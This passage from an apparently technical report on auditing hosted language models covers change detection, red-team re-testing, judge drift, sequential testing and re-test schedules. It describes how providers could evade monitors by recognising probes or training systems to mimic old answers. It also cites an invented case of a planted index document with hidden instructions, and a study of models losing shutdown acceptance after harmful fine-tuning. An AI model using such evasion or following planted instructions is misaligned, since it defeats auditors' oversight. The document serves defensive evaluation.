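| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year probably leaves out many small changes. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, and the shift of 0.15 in the worked example would not have counted. The method's high sensitivity on TinyChange therefore does not apply to this field study.

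Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so this count overstates how much more often they changed than closed ones. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure count as closed and all the others as open, open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year and closed ones about 0.3 times. Published weights evidently don't guarantee that a host will serve them the same way from month to month.

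The absence of detected changes at OpenAI is harder to interpret. If changes come at random, finding none in 6.9 years of combined tracking is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's own metadata, however, suggests frequent changes. Its responses can include a field called `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values over two months for six model names. They concluded that none of the six, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify a fixed system. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI often changes its configuration in ways that barely affect the probabilities. Facchini's finding that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed between September 2025 and September 2026 doesn't contradict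 the log-probability study either, because that study's charts end in December 2025 and the change may have come later.

For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models to reason first. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so these figures may not apply to the most expensive models.

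They had already checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But eight is a small number, and the studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more frequent.

The main weakness of all these field results is that outsiders can't verify which system answered a request, so researchers usually can't tell a correct alarm from a false one. When the log-probability team asked about some of their suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the eight B3IT alarms does match an entry in Together AI's public changelog, for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected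 Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that compares 800 short answers every few hours. In tests on their own server, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it correctly raised an alarm about the host Parasail, although nobody had replaced the model. Parasail confirmed the change, explaining that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier.

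The monitor also found large differences between hosts of the same model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. When an endpoint varies as much as DeepInfra's did, a tester can hardly tell a lasting change from its normal behaviour.

Different tests can also disagree about the same endpoint. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three tests on nine live endpoints. Model equality testing accepted only one endpoint as matching its reference. A test that ranks each answer against a local copy of the model accepted two, and AgentProv's own test, which is based on the tools a model chooses to call, accepted seven. AgentProv's test may have accepted more because it is less sensitive to hidden system prompts, as the paper suggests, or because it misses real changes. Nobody can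 tell which without knowing what the hosts were running.

### How providers can block or evade a monitor

Even an honest provider can make monitoring impossible by changing its API. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API, so single-token requests stopped working on OpenRouter. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to prevent monitoring.

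B3IT also needs a very low temperature, which some current models no longer allow. It must have access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hide the model's reasoning.

A response cache can accidentally hide a model change from a monitor, because it may keep returning a stored answer to the letter "x" after the change. Log probabilities normally fluctuate a little, so values that repeat to the last digit would be a warning sign of caching.

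A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and send only those to the original model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, which is to train the new system to give the old answers to expected probes. Fixed, unusual prompts such as a lone letter or a request for random digits are easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test whose queries look like ordinary traffic, but it requires a local copy of the genuine model, which customers of a closed model can't get. Chauvin and colleagues argue that evasion is risky for providers because being caught would hurt their reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

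*KBF* (2026) points out that gateways change their suppliers and settings so often that a tester who relies on past answers may never collect a stable baseline.

### Why a harmless probe can miss a new filter

When a provider trains a model further, nearly all of its weights change a little, and so do the probabilities it computes after the letter "x". A new system prompt also affects these probabilities, because it comes before the "x" in the model's input. A safety filter can change which requests succeed without affecting them. Suppose the bank's provider adds a classifier that blocks requests for software exploits. Requests that succeeded in March may now fail, but the classifier lets the "x" through, and the model computes the same probabilities as before. $S$ therefore stays within its normal range, even if the monitor sends the probe a million times.

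A monitor that sends only harmless probes would also miss the removal of a filter, which is more dangerous. Judging by its announcement, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 in July 2026 was a filter change that such a monitor would miss. The monitor would also miss routing rules that send only sensitive requests to another model.

When a harmless probe raises an alarm, it doesn't show whether safety has improved or worsened. It would probably have detected OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, since the weights had changed, but it would not have revealed the sycophancy. Parasail's change of hardware raised an alarm, although small rounding differences rarely affect refusals. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check to show testers when to investigate more thoroughly.

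To detect changes in a filter, the monitor has to send requests that the filter might block and record whether it gets an answer, a refusal or a block. Requests that the filter only just blocks or only just allows should be the most informative, because a small shift in the filter's threshold would reverse the outcome. Such requests cost more than requests for a single token and may break the provider's terms of use, so testers may need permission to send them every day.

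Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, reduced the number of queries in an audit of a language-model API by up to 61% by choosing each prompt based on the earlier answers. But Bortolato notes that a monitor can't detect failures under actions that nobody tries. In such an audit the actions are the prompts, so if the list contains only harmless prompts, choosing among them more cleverly will not reveal a change in how the chatbot handles harmful requests.

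## Designing a re-test and comparing it with the first test

A change alarm can show the bank that its chatbot's answers have shifted, but the bank has to repeat its red-team test to learn whether attacks now succeed more often. Comparing the June results with those from March is rarely straightforward, because the judge, the attack software and the testers' own code change as well as the chatbot. Testers therefore have to keep these parts fixed where they can and measure any change in the rest.

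### Recording the first test

The quality of a re-test depends largely on what the testers saved from the first test. For each attempt, they need the complete request with its settings and system prompt, the time, and the raw response, including the model name listed in it. They should also save any retrieved passages and note whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

Each judge's verdicts are also worth keeping. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco saved all five judges' verdicts on every apparent success, so a different rule for combining them can be applied later without judging anything again. The choice of rule matters because the judges disagreed widely. Of the same 6,840 attempts, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

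### A frozen set and a fresh set of prompts

Testers send the frozen set word for word in both tests and use it for the comparison. The fresh set contains attacks that have appeared since March, and testers can adapt it as they learn what works. Abbas and colleagues also recommend testing every update on a persistent set and a new one. For the persistent set, they suggest counting the requests whose outcome changes after the update, such as from a refusal to an answer. Testers can then inspect those requests, but the count leaves out requests that were answered both times, even if the second answer is more harmful.

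The frozen set must include the prompts that failed in March. Suppose the chatbot complies at random with 3% of attack attempts, whatever the prompt. If the testers resend only the six prompts that succeeded, they should expect 0.18 successes, so they will probably see none and conclude that somebody has fixed the chatbot. If they resend all 200, they should expect six. Real prompts differ in how well they work, so resending only the successful ones usually causes a smaller error than this, but it still makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

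Automated attacks are harder to keep the same between tests, because an attacker model writes the prompts during the test. Franco's stronger attacker in the second round, for example, left it unclear how much the models themselves differed. Testers can avoid this by keeping the old attacker on their own machine, or by saving its prompts and sending them again. Saved prompts introduce a different bias, because the attacker refined them against the March system. They may work less well on the June system even if it is no safer.

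The success rate on the fresh set can't be compared with the March rate, because it reflects the testers' skill in choosing prompts as well as the chatbot's weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that such adaptive testing can prove that a weakness exists but can't estimate an average rate, and that passing it does not by itself certify a system as robust. To find out whether a new attack would have worked in March, the bank can try it on the March snapshot, if the provider still serves it.

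Chouldechova and colleagues add that both sets should include a prompt only if an answer that complies with it would count as harmful. Otherwise, a chatbot that has merely become more helpful will appear to have become less safe.

### Fresh answers and repeated prompts

Testers should bypass the response cache during the main test, and run a smaller test with the cache on to see what customers receive.

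Testers should also send each prompt several times. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test combines several temperatures. At temperature 1, three answers led to the same verdict as the full set of samples only about 95% of the time. The need for repeats also varies by subject. For 89% of the prompts asking for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same verdict. This happened with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

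Repeats improve an estimate of the overall success rate less than new prompts do, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If each of $n$ prompts gets $k$ answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of independent attempts is

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If a test sends 200 prompts five times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 333 independent answers. Sending 1,000 different prompts once each would give 1,000 independent answers.

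### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, which is how much results vary when the chatbot hasn't changed, testers run the whole test twice over the same period, alternating requests between the two runs. Any difference between the runs then comes from sampling, rounding or the judge. If June's two runs give success rates of 4% and 6%, a two-point rise since March could be noise.

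Repeated runs are needed even at temperature 0. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models answered the same prompts several times at that setting. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the paper's summary measure, the harm gap, moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. The paper also notes that its statistical test could not detect this variation. A confidence interval computed from one run may be too narrow for the same reason.

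Two simultaneous runs don't capture variation between days, so testers should repeat the pair later, as Facchini did with one audit after five weeks. If the two pairs differ more than the runs within each pair do, the chatbot ordinarily varies more than one afternoon's testing suggests.

### An unchanged model as a control

The bank can also send the frozen prompts to an open-weight model on its own machine, using the same model files, software and settings in March and June. Because this control stays the same, any change in its score beyond the noise floor must come from the test itself, such as from the judge or the testers' code.

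Suppose the chatbot's attack success rate rises from 5% to 8% and the control's rises from 12% to 15%. Both rates have risen by three percentage points, so the testers should look for a fault in the test before they blame the provider. If the control stays at 12%, a fault in the test is much less likely.

The control needs a success rate well away from 0% and 100%, so that its score can rise or fall. The control is better for finding a fault than for correcting one, because its sampling error adds to the uncertainty and a new judge may treat its answers differently from the chatbot's.

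### When the judge changes

A judge model can change in all the ways a chatbot can. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge assigned different labels to answers it had scored a day earlier, although the researchers had changed nothing. The probable cause was that the command-line program they used to reach the judge had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before their prompt. A Claude judge repeated its earlier decision on 95.3% of the same 150 answers.

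Deliberately replacing the judge can have an even larger effect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models caught 6% to 65%. Switching between these judges could therefore change the bank's measured success rate several-fold.

Nor can the bank assume that a newer judge is simply stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

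- The new judge may score everything higher or lower but keep roughly the same order. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. A correction fitted on a sample of answers can repair the average.
- The new judge may rank the answers differently. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula based on the old scores can recover the new order, so testers have to score the old answers again.
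- The new judge may stop distinguishing between answers. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each. Testers should not use such a judge.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems before adopting a new judge, using about 200 calls on a fixed sample. The sample has to come from the bank's own test, because they studied research proposals rather than harmful answers, and the third problem did not appear when the same Mistral models judged computer code.

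The best remedy is to score the old and new transcripts together, with the same judge and instructions, in one session. If a better judge is now available, testers can use it for both. *QuantiBias* did this for comparisons that spanned the software update, using samples of 150 older answers to limit the work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, re-scored stored responses with four judges. The measured success rates differed because the judges disagreed on whether an outline of an attack, without its harmful details, counted as a success. But switching from the original judge to the one used for the main results did not overturn any of the paper's comparisons between two forms of the same attack.

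*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that even when the same judge is used for both tests, its error rates can differ between the two sets of answers, which can reverse the order of the success rates. Suppose the true rate falls from 8% in March to 6% in June. The March model hides harmful details in long, cautious answers, and the judge catches only half of the harmful answers. The June model is blunter, and the judge catches 90%. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in both months, the measured rate rises from 4.9% to 6.3%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, which requires people to label a sample of answers from both March and June.

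*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large US retailer checks for judge drift in daily use. A language model scores the retailer's product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The software compares each run with the past seven days to catch sudden changes, and the past seven days with the past 30 to catch gradual ones. A fall of 1.5 points in the average score triggers a warning. This check can't distinguish worse recommendations from a stricter judge, so Nesen and colleagues intend it to be used alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples. If the scores on the fixed set change, the judge has changed. They chose the warning levels from experience and have not yet measured how often the warnings are false.

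### How many prompts a re-test needs

A test without a single success does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. The test therefore leaves open a true rate of close to 1%. For quick estimates, testers can divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit whenever there are no successes.

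Detecting a change takes many more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 0.05 significance level, testers need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

prompts in each run. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per run.

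| Rise to detect | Independent prompts per run |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 2% to 10% | 130 |

With 200 prompts per run, the bank can reliably detect a rise from 3% only if the new rate is about 10% or more. It would usually miss a doubling to 6%.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The formula above assumes that each test uses different prompts. If both tests use the same fixed set of prompts, a paired comparison can detect smaller changes because it removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being stronger than others. Suppose the bank sends the same 1,000 prompts once in each month.

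| | Succeeded in June | Failed in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded in March** | 38 | 12 |
| **Failed in March** | 30 | 920 |

The success rate rose from 5.0% to 6.8%. An unpaired test, which ignores which prompts succeeded, gives a p-value of about 0.09. McNemar's test uses only the 42 prompts whose outcome changed. If the chatbot is the same in both months, each of these prompts is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, so about 21 should be new successes. The actual number was 30. The test statistic is

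$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.006. (An exact calculation, equivalent to tossing 42 coins, gives 0.008.) The same data are thus inconclusive in the unpaired test and strong evidence of a change in the paired one.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 21 prompts had begun to succeed and 21 others had begun to fail, the p-value would be 1, even though the chatbot might now have different weaknesses. Comparing the number of changed results with the noise floor can reveal this. If June's two simultaneous runs disagree on 15 prompts and March and June disagree on 42, the chatbot has probably changed even if its success rate has not.

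### When a re-test finds no difference

Testers who want to show that nothing important has changed need an equivalence test, because a large p-value doesn't prove stability. They decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable, for example two percentage points either way, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests each limit separately at the 0.05 level.

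Suppose 20 of 1,000 shared prompts succeed only in March and 22 only in June. The difference is 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of about −0.9 to +1.3 points, so the bank can conclude that the success rate on this kind of prompt has changed by less than two points. With 200 prompts, of which four succeed only in March and four only in June, the difference is zero, but the bank can't draw the same conclusion because the 90% interval is about −2.3 to +2.3 points. McNemar's test finds no significant difference in either case. If the bank is worried only about the chatbot becoming less safe, it needs to check just the upper limit.

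The bank has to decide how much change is acceptable, based on its judgement of risk, before anyone sees the data. Zhang and Yang calculated their limits from the results and rightly call them exclusion bounds. These bounds show how large an effect the data rule out, but not whether a smaller effect would be acceptable.

### An instrument with known precision

Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) combines repeated runs, a control and equivalence bounds in one test. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The study covers two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

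Thirty questions test whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires, and another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan worded each of these in six ways but counted the thirty questions, rather than the 180 wordings, as independent. The third part is 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate model classified each answer as aligned or not.

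Kaplan had every version of the models answer every question twice to measure the random variation between runs. Two runs of the same version typically differed by about three percentage points on the questions about self-interest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created changes of known strength by training the models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. To separate the effect of harmful advice from the effect of training in general, Kaplan compared each model with the same model trained only on correct answers. Kaplan also ran the unmodified model in every session as a control. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points.

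| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. The 90% interval for its change lay within three points of zero, so it would have passed an equivalence test with a limit of five points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. In another experiment, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens reduced the change at the 75% level from 21 points to 5. A re-test therefore has to use the same reasoning setting as the first test, and testing with reasoning both on and off is safer where the provider allows it.

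Kaplan also reports the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time. This was about three points on self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, which is too coarse for most red-team comparisons. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

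In a preliminary run, aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the average over seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear change. Testers should therefore examine each category of harm separately. Results for the same unmodified model also differed by up to three points between servers. Kaplan recommends running all versions on one server, but the bank can't choose its provider's servers.

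Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it assesses, because its errors cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. The argument fails if an update changes the judge's error rates, as in the example of the blunter June model. Running the same model twice would not reveal this, because both runs produce the same kind of answers. Kaplan did not test closed models or updates by providers, so the instrument's precision in those cases is unknown.

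### Checking continuously

A bank that rechecks its growing results every day with an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false alarm, as Zhou and colleagues note. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a judge, in which software repeats a significance test on recent results each time a new result arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated periods in which nothing had changed.

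An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running score that starts at 1 and behaves like the money of a gambler who bets on each new result, against the claim that the system has not changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds the starting amount. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With an alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the bank checks the score.

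Suppose the bank's baseline success rate is 2% and it wants to detect a rise to 6%. After each prompt, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result at 6% divided by its probability at 2%:

$$\text{success: } \frac{0.06}{0.02} = 3, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx 0.959.$$

The bet is fair at the baseline rate, since 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 is 1. Three successes in the first 20 prompts bring the score to about 13, and a success on the next prompt would raise it to 40 and trigger the alarm.

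If the true rate is 6%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.0267 per prompt. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the score reaches 20 after about 112 prompts on average, or somewhat more because the final success usually carries it past 20. The score tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 3.7%, so if the rate rises only to 3%, the alarm will probably never sound. The bank could detect smaller changes by betting on a smaller rise, but it would take longer to detect large ones. The bank should also draw the prompts at random, because a run of unusually strong prompts could raise the score even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

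The score has to be restarted to catch late changes quickly. While the rate stays at 2%, the logarithm of the score falls by an average of 0.019 per prompt, so after 1,000 prompts the score is typically around 0.000000006. If the rate then jumps to 6%, the score takes about 820 more prompts to reach 20, instead of the 112 it would take after a restart.

If the bank restarts the score at 1 every week, each week has its own false-alarm risk of up to 5%. The bank can keep the risk for the whole year to 5% by dividing the initial value of 1 equally among 52 scores, starting one each week and adding them all together. A single score then has to grow 1,040-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 260 prompts at a rate of 6%. Zhou and colleagues also include versions of the score for changes that begin partway through.

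The bank may want a separate score for each of ten categories of harm. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways of combining them. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, raises the alarm when any one score reaches 200, ten times the usual threshold. If the bank instead averages the scores, or multiplies them when the categories are independent, it can raise the alarm when the combined score reaches the usual 20.

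| Scores in the ten categories | Highest score (alarm at 200) | Average (alarm at 20) | Product (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 250, nine at 0.5 | 250, alarm | 25, alarm | 0.5, no alarm |
| All ten at 2 | 2, no alarm | 2, no alarm | 1,024, alarm |

Multiplication works best when the chatbot has become slightly worse in every category, and the other two methods work best when it has become much worse in one. Bharti and colleagues also build a test that balances these two strengths.

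*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the old and new models, rates the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and uses a small neural network to learn how to bet on the difference. Some changes are too small to justify an alarm, so the test includes a tolerance, and its betting score tends to grow only if the difference exceeds a chosen amount. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected the removal of safety training in almost 80% of runs even for the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. It typically needed hundreds of prompts.

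Continuous monitoring also needs protection against judge drift. Li mixes in a fixed set of human-labelled answers, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. A second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A worse product can't affect this gap, because the fixed answers never change. If only the first e-process raises an alarm, Li's method attributes the change to the product. If the second also raises one, either before the first or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the change to the judge.

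Li tested this with 200 labelled answers, scoring one of them after every five new items. When the judge changed from one Gemini model to another, the method detected the change in all 60 simulations with assistant answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, after a median of about 500 items. When Li instead told the judge to be stricter, which made the assistant answers appear worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 simulations. In a separate test with artificially lowered scores, only 50 labelled answers and one check every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed most changes in the judge to the product. A small set of labelled answers can therefore give the bank false confidence in its explanation.

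### Finding the part that changed

Once the testers have ruled out the judge and chance, they can look for the cause among the June system's components. They restore the March version of one component at a time, such as the model, the index or the filter, and run the frozen prompts after each swap. If restoring the March index brings the success rate back from 9% to 3%, the new index is at least part of the cause.

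The testers should also add one June component at a time to the March system, because two changes may be harmful only in combination. In the invented example below, the June index contains a planted document with hidden instructions that only the June model follows.

| Model | Index | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 3% |
| June | March | 3% |
| March | June | 3% |
| June | June | 9% |

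Neither change alone affects the March system, and undoing either one in the June system fixes the problem. Three components give eight combinations of March and June versions, and testing all of them reveals every such interaction.

Saved records make some swaps easier. If the bank runs its own output filter and saved the unfiltered answers from March, it can pass those answers through the June filter without calling the model. It can also give the June model the saved passages that the chatbot retrieved in March, which separates a change in the model from a change in the index.

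Nesen and colleagues used a swap of this kind to check a proposed repair. After their monitor flagged poor product bundles, they compared the existing algorithms with new ones on the same 99 starting products. The share of recommendations the judge rated poor fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. The new algorithms also produced about a third as many recommendations, so the result reflects the whole replacement rather than better choices alone.

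If the bank rents its model, it can restore its own system prompt, index and filter, and it can call the March snapshot until the provider retires it. It can't restore the provider's old filter or serving software. If another host offers the same snapshot without the provider's filter, a comparison may help, but that host's hardware and settings may also differ. If the bank has restored everything it can and the success rate stays at 9%, the cause probably lies with the provider, and only the provider can identify it.

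## When to re-test and how long a result may be relied on

The bank can't repeat its whole red-team test every day, so it has to decide when to re-test. It can do so at fixed intervals, after an announced change, or after an alarm from a detector. Each option leaves different changes undetected, and for different lengths of time.

### Three schedules

A fixed interval is easy to plan and doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation. Suppose the bank resends its frozen prompts every 30 days, and a harmful change is equally likely to come at any moment. The change goes unnoticed for 15 days on average and 30 days at most. A working daily alarm cuts the average to half a day. If attackers make 50 attempts a day and the change raises their success rate from 3% to 9%, they gain about 45 successes in 15 days, but only one or two in half a day.

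Both averages assume that the first test after the change detects it. If tests are $T$ days apart and each has an independent chance $p$ of detecting the change, the average delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A test with 200 prompts has only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. With one test a month, such a rise would go undetected for about 85 days on average.

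A monthly test can also miss a short incident. xAI disabled its bot 16 hours after the faulty update of July 2025, and a monthly test would have had about a 2% chance of falling within those hours. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted about four days, so the chance would have been 13%.

Testing when a change is announced is the only schedule that can prevent exposure entirely, because the bank can test a new model before switching to it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that operators of industrial systems record the model's identifier with every decision and replay a set of past faults whenever the model is updated. It also recommends accepting the update only if a separate validator approves the resulting actions, even if the model's wording has barely changed.

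Facchini likewise argues that audits should be prompted by events rather than the calendar, and lists three such events: a retirement notice, a redirect and a changed fingerprint (the configuration code in some API responses). A changed fingerprint seems a better reason for a quick check than for a new audit, since OpenAI's fingerprints have proved too unstable to identify a fixed system. A bigger weakness is that this approach depends on timely announcements. Google, for example, gave no advance warning of the `gemini-3.7-flash` redirect.

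A detector can catch some unannounced changes, but harmless probes miss many changes to filters. Suppose a daily alarm catches 70% of harmful changes, after half a day on average, and a monthly test catches the rest, after 15 days on average. The overall average delay is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 15, or about five days. The bank needs both, because without the monthly test the remaining 30% could go unnoticed indefinitely.

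### Estimating how long a result lasts

tairc proposes giving each evaluation a "half-life" instead of one expiry date for all of them. A pinned model that extracts data with a fixed prompt and a stable source can keep its result for a long time. A consumer chatbot with an alias and live search needs much more frequent tests, as does any system whose failures would be serious.

In field data on APIs, Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 large changes per endpoint per year. If large changes come at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that none has occurred after $t$ years is roughly $e^{-\lambda t}$. At 0.86 changes a year, this chance is about 81% after three months, 50% after nearly ten months and 42% after a year. At 2.4 changes a year, the rate in the later study of border inputs, it falls to 50% after about three and a half months.

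These figures can help the bank decide when to check its result, but they don't show when the result becomes wrong, because many changes don't affect refusals and the data don't include filter changes. Rates also differed between providers, so the record for the bank's own provider would be a better guide, if the bank has one.

### Combining a probe, a suite and a full exercise

The bank can combine the schedules by running cheap tests often and expensive ones when there is a reason.

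| Test | When the bank runs it | What it consists of | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily probe | Every day | A few one-token requests, and some prompts close to the filter's limit | Changes that affect only other kinds of request; whether safety has become better or worse |
| Medium suite | After an alarm, after the bank changes its own components, and once a month regardless | About 1,000 frozen prompts, with an unchanged model as a control | New attack techniques; planted documents that none of the prompts retrieves |
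| Full red-team exercise | Before a model replacement, or immediately after an unexpected one; also when an important new attack appears | People and automated attackers who adapt to the chatbot's answers | Anything that changes afterwards |

If the probe raises an alarm, the bank can run the medium suite that night. If the suite rules out a rise of more than two percentage points, the bank records the change and collects new reference answers for the probe. If the success rate has tripled, the bank can restrict the chatbot while it looks for the cause. A probe with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day would trigger the suite needlessly about four times a year, which most companies could afford.

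The medium suite needs a separate threshold for each risk category. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies write down what they require of a hosted model, test it by risk category, and block an update if any category falls below its threshold. In a small exploratory trial, category scores showed declines that were not visible in the overall average. How to set the thresholds and how to handle the computing that repeated tests require are still open problems. If a suite of 1,000 prompts is split evenly across ten categories, each category has only 100 prompts, which is enough to detect a large decline but not a small one.

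### Three triggers for providers

Providers know about most changes before their customers do. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose rules requiring providers to act when a change meets one of three conditions. The last column of the table shows how their proposal would apply to cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Trigger | Condition | What the provider would have to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
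| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation, and possibly reconsider the model's legal classification | DeepSeek's retrained V4 Flash, if its refusals changed |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold, or follow a required format less reliably | Update the documentation | The changed pattern of bias in GPT-4.1 |
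| Changed component | The provider alters a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | Fable 5's new classifier in July 2026 |

The component trigger is the most useful addition because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring a difference in behaviour. But it works only if the provider knows something has changed. Anthropic could have logged its routine load-balancing change in August 2025, but not the effect on misrouted requests, which it hadn't yet discovered.

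Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, and the proposal names what to measure without giving figures. Whether a change requires a full re-test could depend on those figures. For example, Fable 5's new classifier was a changed component, which calls for a log entry. It also changed what the system refused, and if that change counted as significant, Anthropic would have had to repeat the full evaluation.

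Any threshold gives providers a reason to optimise for the reference tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest rotating the tests or giving private tests to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Rotation also makes results harder to compare, because the prompts differ. A regulator could keep one private set of tests fixed for comparison and replace part of another set at each round.

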